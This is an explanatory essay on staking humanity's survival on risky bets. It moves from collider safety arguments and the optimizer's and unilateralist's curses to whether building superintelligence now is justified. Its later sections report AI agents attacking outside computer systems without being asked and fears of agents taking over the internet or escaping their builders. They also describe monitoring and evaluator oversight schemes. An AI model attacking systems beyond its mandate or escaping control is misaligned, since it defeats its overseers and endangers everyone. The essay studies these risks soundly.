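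Calculating cautiously might not have prevented this mistake. The atmosphere report exaggerated the reactivity of nitrogen to guard against errors in the numbers it used, but nobody can exaggerate the effect of a reaction they haven't thought of. Ord and colleagues therefore say that pessimistic assumptions aren't enough, and that a safety case also has to hold up if its theory, model or calculations are wrong.

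### What did the collider bounds promise?

Half a century after Trinity, physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, machines that smash tiny particles together at almost the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York began operating in 2000. Critics had suggested three ways in which it might end the world:

- It could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.
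- It could trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space itself changes into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- It could create a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The case for safety rested mostly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon, the planets and one another for billions of years. Many of these collisions are more violent than any in a laboratory. If they could create deadly strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

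Two groups of physicists used this idea to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars, since strangelets would make stars explode. They found that the chance of a fast catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below one in 50 million. Busza and three colleagues used the survival of the Moon and reached bounds between about one in 50 billion and one in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

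Kent objected that these numbers were less reassuring than they looked. With six billion people alive, a chance of one in 50 million means up to 120 deaths on average, and one in 100,000 means up to 60,000. Few physicists would call an experiment safe if the evidence could not rule out that it would certainly kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues had at first described a bound of about one in 10,000, or 600,000 deaths on average, as leaving a comfortable margin of error. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, though their bound would have allowed about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

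Busza and colleagues withdrew their claims about the margin after Kent criticised them, and said they relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent accepted that this might be defensible. He was more troubled that the American government had, as he understood it, approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to that report.

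Kent also stressed that a bound is different from an estimate. A person who searches a house for an hour and finds no gas leak can say that a large leak is unlikely, but hasn't shown that there is a small one. The figure of 120 deaths is therefore an upper bound, if the assumptions behind it were right, and the true number could easily have been zero.

Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even ignoring future generations. This equals one expected death every 170,000 years, a standard that hardly any activity could meet. But the calculation does show that regulators were demanding far more evidence about small doses of radiation than about a global catastrophe.

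The strangelet argument also had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the yearly risk the argument was meant to establish, but even if the argument were flawed, the collider would be very unlikely to be deadly.

### Why survival is weak evidence

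The cosmic ray argument is less reliable when it depends on the Earth's survival. Suppose a million planets have intelligent life, and natural collisions destroy all but one of them. The inhabitants of the last planet, the only observers left, see an unbroken record of survival and wrongly conclude that such collisions are harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people would see their own planet intact even if most places in the universe were destroyed every 10,000 years.

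We can get around this problem by looking at things whose destruction would have left observers alive. The planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there, and so are stars more than ten billion years old. That is good evidence against disasters caused by black holes or strangelets, unless the destruction of another planet would have destroyed the Earth too.

Vacuum decay needs a different argument, because nobody could observe it and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom base theirs on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If places in the universe were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before destruction was likely to reach them. The Earth's late formation makes it very unlikely that such events strike a given place more than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger these disasters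 at least a thousand times as often as the collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this argument contains a fundamental error. The Earth's formation date is informative only about catastrophes that can ruin a place before a planet forms there. Most of the disasters on Tegmark and Bostrom's list would destroy planets that already exist. Hostile robots colonising the galaxy, for instance, are unlikely to wait billions of years for a habitable planet to appear. The objection seems right, but vacuum decay does affect empty space, so the argument still applies to vacuum decay, where it was most needed.

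Even so, RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published a correction for this bias, and the correction then attracted a serious objection. These discoveries show that several capable groups could study a short list of disasters and still miss problems in the reasoning, though neither suggested that the collider was dangerous.

### Black holes and dead stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which is much more powerful than RHIC, revived the fear of black holes. Physicists expected any black hole it created to evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this process, and some physicists hoped to use the LHC to test the prediction. Critics asked how an untested prediction could guarantee everyone's safety.

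Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) by building a case that didn't rely on evaporation alone. Ord and colleagues describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
2. If they were stable, those with an electric charge would probably keep it. Cosmic rays would create them too, and their charge would slow them down and trap them inside the Earth. The Earth would then already have faced the same danger.
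3. If they were stable and also lost their charge, black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC stayed behind. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, would stop even the fast ones. Any black hole able to consume the Earth before its natural end would have consumed these stars long ago, and astronomers can see very old ones.

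Suppose each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But if a single mistake about gravity had a 1 in 1,000 chance of undermining all three, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 1,000. The evidence from dead stars is valuable because it depends much less on theories about how black holes evaporate.

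Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano mentioned a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small means very little by itself, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly larger.

Ord and colleagues thought that the LHC's safety report did not settle whether the experiment was safe. They supposed that people would accept an expected death toll of 1,000, and that the report's argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought that so low a figure needed its own justification.

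This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but 0.15% may be easier to justify than they suggest. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the feared disaster likely. For strangelets to destroy the Earth, for example, they would still have to exist, carry the right charge, survive and grow. Someone could reasonably think that the Earth would survive under almost every set of physical laws that would make the report wrong. But that is a judgement about unknown physics, and nobody has a record of such judgements to check it against.

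The argument from dead stars also has limits, because each larger collider needs its own safety case. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with much higher energies. They could again exclude electrically charged stable black holes, but for uncharged ones they had to work through theories with different numbers of dimensions and several new ways the black holes might form in nature.

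### Why the most attractive estimate is probably too high

The errors discussed so far could make a bet look better or worse than it is. But people choose the bets that look best, and a bet can look best because it is good or because somebody has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

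EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example with three options whose true value is zero. Each option's estimated value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

The same thing happens with estimates of risk. Suppose a government is considering ten projects, each of which has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Its experts are equally likely to estimate the risk of any project at 5% or 15%. The chance that at least one project gets the lower figure is over 99.9%. If a win would make the world 8% better, the break-even risk is about 7.4%. The government will therefore almost certainly find a project that seems worth the risk, although it should refuse all ten.

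The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains that someone who picks the option that looks best isn't necessarily choosing badly. That option may well be the best one available, but it is a mistake to believe its estimated value. The mistake may do little harm to someone who has to pick one of several holidays. It matters far more to someone considering staking everything, because they have to decide whether any of the bets is better than refusing them all.

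Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what was reasonable to expect beforehand, and adjusting the least reliable estimates most. If the true values of similar options usually vary about as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average. For example, if the average is zero, an option estimated at 2 should count as 1. This adjustment is difficult to make for a new kind of bet, because nobody knows the average value of similar bets or how much their values usually vary.

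Their paper is also a modest example of the problem Ord and colleagues describe. A year after it appeared, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reported that a simulation error had made some of the original paper's figures for expected disappointment wrong, though its general conclusions still held.

### Why the most confident person acts first

A similar bias appears when several people could each take the same bet for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for the world but independently estimate the value of acting. Because it takes only one of them to act, the person with the highest estimate determines whether the bet is taken.

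Suppose the true value of the bet is −1, so nobody should take it, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the bet is good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

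One remedy is for each person to ask what it would mean if no one else were willing to act. If three equally informed people have declined the same bet, their refusal is evidence that it is worse than it seems. Under the paper's assumptions, four people should each act only if their estimate is above 1 instead of above zero. In the example, that reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to about 9%. They could also share their evidence, hold a vote or leave the decision to an institution that everyone accepts.

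The bias reverses when anyone can block a bet. Then the most pessimistic person decides, and a group may refuse a worthwhile bet because one member has underestimated it. This is another drawback of giving everyone a veto. A majority vote avoids both problems because the result depends on the people whose estimates fall in the middle, though it helps less if they have all made the same mistake.

Critics reply that history supports acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and eccentrics seem to have started much of what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. One possible answer is that people remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger answer, for bets that stake everything, is that humanity survived every risk past dissidents took, so their record can't show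 what happens when someone is wrong about a risk to everyone.

### Do these doubts forbid everything?

Any argument that an activity is safe could be flawed, so even an ordinary activity could conceivably cause a disaster. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to have that effect, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out when someone can describe a particular way for an experiment to cause a disaster and nobody can describe a comparable danger in not running it.

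The doubts also matter less when the payoff is larger. An extra risk of one in a million is important if an experiment would make humanity's future less than a millionth better, which may be true of many experiments in particle physics. The same risk is trivial if winning would make the future a tenth better, since the break-even risk is then 9%. A strict Kelly bettor would still refuse, because no argument is certain to be free of mistakes, but that rule would forbid almost anything if someone could describe how it might lead to disaster.

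Refusing a bet can be dangerous too, and people may be equally wrong about that danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large set of trials to calculate the odds from. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements, and that doing nothing doesn't avoid this, because it is also a choice with uncertain results.

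Suppose experts put the risk of a bet at 1% and the risk of refusing it at 5%, but each estimate has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 30%. Allowing for these possible errors raises the risk of the bet to 3.9% and the risk of refusing to 7.5%, so the bet is still safer. Someone who applies the doubt only to the bet would compare 3.9% with 5% and think the choice much closer than it is.

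The estimates for betting and for refusing aren't always equally doubtful, however. Humanity has long lived with earthquakes and volcanoes. Survival is weak evidence about disasters that would have killed everyone, but geologists can study smaller eruptions. If the bet is on a new technology, which has no such record, its estimate is less reliable than the one for refusing and needs a larger adjustment. If the danger of refusing comes from other new technology, such as engineered viruses, both estimates may be poor.

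The claim that refusing the bet means certain ruin needs as much evidence as the claim that the bet is certainly safe. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of ruin without the bet at 99.9%, but there is a 20% chance that the forecast is flawed and the true figure is 30%. The overall chance of ruin is then about 86%, so refusing would preserve everything about one time in seven instead of one time in a thousand.

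### What can support near-certainty?

A long record of success is the most familiar evidence of good odds, but it must be extremely long to show that a risk is very small. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a hundred times, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million times, the tester needs about three million. Nobody can build up such a record for a bet that might end everything the first time it fails.

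Natural events sometimes provide evidence about an experiment's risks. Physicists could argue that the risks from colliders were so small only because cosmic rays had already produced far more violent collisions than any collider could. The comparison has to match the experiment in whatever makes it dangerous, including the speed of any new particles. It must also rely on the survival of objects whose destruction people would have lived to see.

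Independent arguments can increase confidence in the odds, as they did for the LHC, provided no single mistake would invalidate them all. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and testing the same theory on smaller, more common accidents. If a theory correctly predicts how often minor failures happen, there is some reason to trust it about major ones, but only if both have the same causes.

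People who want an experiment to go ahead are likely to accept reassuring arguments too easily, just as people who oppose it may accept alarming ones. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the work between a team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a team that tries to show that the danger is real, each criticising the other in turn. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* likewise argues for a devil's advocate, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the whole world is at stake. Kent adds that the experts involved should include some with nothing to gain from the experiment, and that people should agree on an acceptable risk well before it takes place. Once a machine is ready to run, it is tempting to accept whatever bound the physicists have reached as low enough.

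If nothing in nature resembles the bet and no small version of it can fail safely, people have only theory and expert judgement to go on. Careful work of that kind might support a claim that the risk is below 1%. That could be enough for a bet that would make the future a tenth better, but it would be far too weak for one that would make the future only a thousandth better, because that bet breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. This is true no matter how many experts put the risk at one in a billion.

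## Does building superintelligence now meet the conditions?

As of November 2026, building superintelligence doesn't meet the conditions. The payoff from success might be very large, though probably smaller than supporters claim. In the main polls, a minority of people want to press ahead, and nobody has produced evidence that could support near-certainty of success.

The bet is to build and run a system that people couldn't stop or correct if it had the wrong goals. Less is at stake with ordinary AI because people can still switch it off. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 requires American officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. An official American statement about superintelligence may therefore be about chatbots that people already use.

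### What would success bring, and to whom?

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and help revive democracy. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warns of lost jobs, power, freedom and dignity, threats to national security and possibly extinction. Amodei partly agrees, since his own list of risks includes economic disruption, misuse and loss of control. Even if AI cures diseases, some people may not get the cures.

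On Jones's figures for γ = 2, infinite wealth alone justifies a risk of about 7%, and infinite wealth with mortality halved justifies about 30%. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical progress, and it isn't clear that medical progress requires superintelligence. Amodei's predictions are about AI in general, and the institute also expects AI tools to help solve pressing problems.

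Suppose ordinary AI would make the future 25% better than it would be without AI, and superintelligence would make it 50% better. Building superintelligence then has a payoff ratio of 1.5 and a break-even risk of 33% compared with having no AI, but a ratio of only 1.2 and a break-even risk of 17% compared with keeping ordinary AI.

### Have people agreed to it?

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy ...". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The two requirements closely match the conditions on confidence and agreement. The Statement sets no requirement for the payoff, so a bigger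 payoff wouldn't lift the ban.

A list of signatures can't show what everyone else thinks, so the institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A reader's comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) highlighted the findings that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proved safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

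The institute had an interest in the outcome, and the wording favoured its side. Waiting "until it is proven safe" seems to have no downside if you assume the proof will arrive, and the headline question doesn't mention what people might lose in the meantime. Nobody can strictly prove that superintelligence is safe, so anyone who took the words literally was choosing a permanent ban.

A September 2026 poll for the news site Politico came closer to posing a real trade-off. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults to choose between two options, which are described in Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report. One was to pause because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks. The other was to continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. According to The Blaze's *Poll*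 (2026), 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% were undecided. In the same survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk of it. Public First ran the poll just after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised these figures.

In the same month, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They backed it by 68% to 25%, with 63% of Republicans in favour, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But the bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and respondents who supported only one of these had no way to indicate that.

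Other polls show little support for stopping AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no regulation. Yet more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence, according to a survey described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). These results are compatible if people want the AI they know but not AI that could escape their control.

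Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Someone with that worry might want tighter controls on users and have no firm view on superintelligence.

None of these polls states the odds, though informal online polls sometimes do. One asks visitors to vote on whether to accept a 10% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 90% chance of a world without disease, where everyone is immensely rich and can live as long as they like. Its respondents are self-selected, so the tally is worthless as a measure of public opinion, but a professional pollster could borrow the question. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would refuse a 10% risk for the wealth alone but accept it if mortality also halved.

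Americans are also only about 4% of the people whose lives are at stake. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, and picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was modest in India and small enough in China to be due to chance. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results show a general preference for caution but don't directly measure views on extinction.

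The polls show that nothing close to the solid majority Häggström asks for has accepted the bet, though they don't rule out that the public would accept it on some terms.

### Who decides now?

The companies do. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

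- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or set a single way of testing. Its four layers could lead a company to build a system more carefully, but the company still decides whether to build it.

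Some people inside the companies object to that. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In October Trump announced a federal task force on the subject, which is due to consult companies, religious organisations and public interest groups and report within 120 days. The government might learn what people want from this consultation, but it doesn't give people the power to refuse.

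### How far apart are the experts?

The most widely quoted estimates of the danger come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

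The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. The mean is arguably the better guide for a decision. If one expert says the risk is 0%, another says 40%, and each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 20%. The difference matters here because Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 7% for infinite wealth at γ = 2. The median, 5%, is below that limit, and the mean, 16.2%, is more than double it.

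Neither number is reliable. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the estimates are too high. Kestin and Soares point to a bias in the other direction, since people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think its dangers are small. The question also covered any future AI, regardless of who builds it or how carefully, so the answers aren't estimates of the risk of building superintelligence now.

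Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. For any break-even risk between those figures, the bet would be worth taking on LeCun's estimate but not on Yampolskiy's. The same paper finds that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety ideas, so skill at building these systems may not make someone a good judge of this risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, considers present models low-risk but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

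Kestin and Soares measured how easily such estimates change. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

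| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most of the audience didn't change their estimates. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between broad bands. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a pattern.

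Still, newcomers' views changed a lot after an hour of argument that included no new experiment, and they felt more confident afterwards. Another speaker might have changed their views just as much in the other direction. Beliefs this easy to shift are a poor basis for staking everything. They are also a reason to be careful about relying on public support, since a persuasive campaign could produce it without anyone learning more about the risk.

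### What the developers say

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet.

He also thought that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two", they could greatly reduce the risk. That view is hard to reconcile with going ahead at full speed. Suppose two more years would halve the risk. By the formula for when to stop waiting, even someone who cares only about surviving to see the benefits should wait until the risk falls to about 7%. Humanity should wait until it falls to about 0.3%, if its other dangers come to 0.1% a year.

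The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. The article also reports that Anthropic co-founder Amodei expects a slower pace to leave more time for testing models. But if a model can escape its builders, finding a problem only by testing it after it is built could be too late.

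By November Amodei had gone further and proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also says he believes developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, the writer on overbetting, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He asks for a better safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use.

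The LHC physicists wrote down their safety argument, and anyone could check its steps. For superintelligence, the public has a chief executive's assurance and a promise to stop. Independent checking might help, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz says AI companies have so far given evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

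### Is this the wrong test?

Amodei says the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. He therefore rejects the idea that it is a bet with fixed odds, which some people imagine as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Developers also release one model, learn from its faults and then build the next, so on this view nobody ever has to decide about everything at once.

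He is right that the risk isn't fixed. But an operation still carries a definite risk on the day, even if more preparation could have lowered it, and the same is true of building superintelligence. If care can lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, that is a reason to refuse the bet at 10%. Working in steps helps only if people survive a failed step and can respond to it. When AI does much of the work of building its successor, the steps also come faster, and developers may reach a system they can't stop before they have finished learning from the last one. Amodei sees this danger, so the laws he proposes would limit how far AI may improve itself without people in control.

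Another argument is that people can reduce some risks only by using the technology. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models an "endless gold mine of insight". AI could also help defend people against other, badly built AI.

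That is a good argument for having built today's models and for studying them thoroughly. It doesn't justify hurrying to build much stronger ones, because researchers can keep studying today's models for as long as there is more to learn from them. What they learn may also not apply to stronger models. Cosmic rays were good evidence about colliders because their collisions were more violent than any in the laboratory, but the AI systems people can safely observe are weaker than the one they are worried about.

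### The argument from competition

A developer who accepts all this may still say that refusing is pointless because somebody else will go ahead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

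The argument has real force, because a rival's launch changes the baseline. Imagine two developers, either of which can launch now at a 20% risk of killing everyone or wait until the risk is 2%. The first launch settles who leads the future, and if they move together each has an equal chance of being first. Each developer values a future led by the other at 80% of one it leads itself. The expected value for one developer is then:

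| | The other waits | The other launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Launch now | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If the other developer is going to launch, joining the race is better than standing aside, at 0.72 against 0.64. But if the other is going to wait, waiting is better. Each developer's doubt that the other will wait is enough to start a race, even if neither is reckless.

In this example, anything that lets the developers verify each other's restraint could end the race. Amodei similarly calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking whether companies keep their commitments. Verification would fail only if each developer valued a future led by the other less than about 63% as much as one it led itself. Each would then launch now, even with proof that the other was waiting.

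The table includes only the two developers' preferences. A person who doesn't mind which of them leads gets 0.98 if both wait and 0.80 if either launches. For everyone in that position, the race adds 18 percentage points to the risk of death for no benefit. It also takes the decision away from them, because a single developer can stake everyone's future. By the unilateralist's curse, that developer will probably be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Competition may make a developer's behaviour reasonable given what its rivals are doing, but that doesn't make the bet a good one or mean that anyone else has accepted it.

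Rivals may not be as close as the argument requires, either. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. Amodei himself says companies could coordinate a slower pace without giving up that lead, and he wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. If the closest race is between two companies in the same country, one government could stop it with an ordinary law.

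Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, including China. A developer who says yes is racing only because others are, and should be working for an agreement. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would say no. If so, competition isn't Amodei's real reason for racing, and the case for building superintelligence now has to rest on the benefits and on his belief that developers can make AI safe.

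### The cost of waiting

The best reason to build superintelligence soon is its potential benefits. If about 170,000 people die every day, some 62 million die during a year's delay, and a successful superintelligence might have prevented many of those deaths. Bostrom's cut-offs show how high a risk this can justify if we count only people now alive.

But a failed launch would kill eight billion people. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of those 62 million, a year's delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 16%, a year of research has to lower it only to about 15.2%. If the risk is already 1%, a year that halves it saves about 40 million lives on average but loses up to 62 million, so anyone who counts only people alive today should stop waiting. Those who also care about later generations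 would wait longer.

People who want to go ahead now therefore need to show that the risk is already about that low, or that another year of research would hardly reduce it, and Amodei claims neither. Not every death during the delay would count against it, because researchers could keep using existing AI to look for cures.
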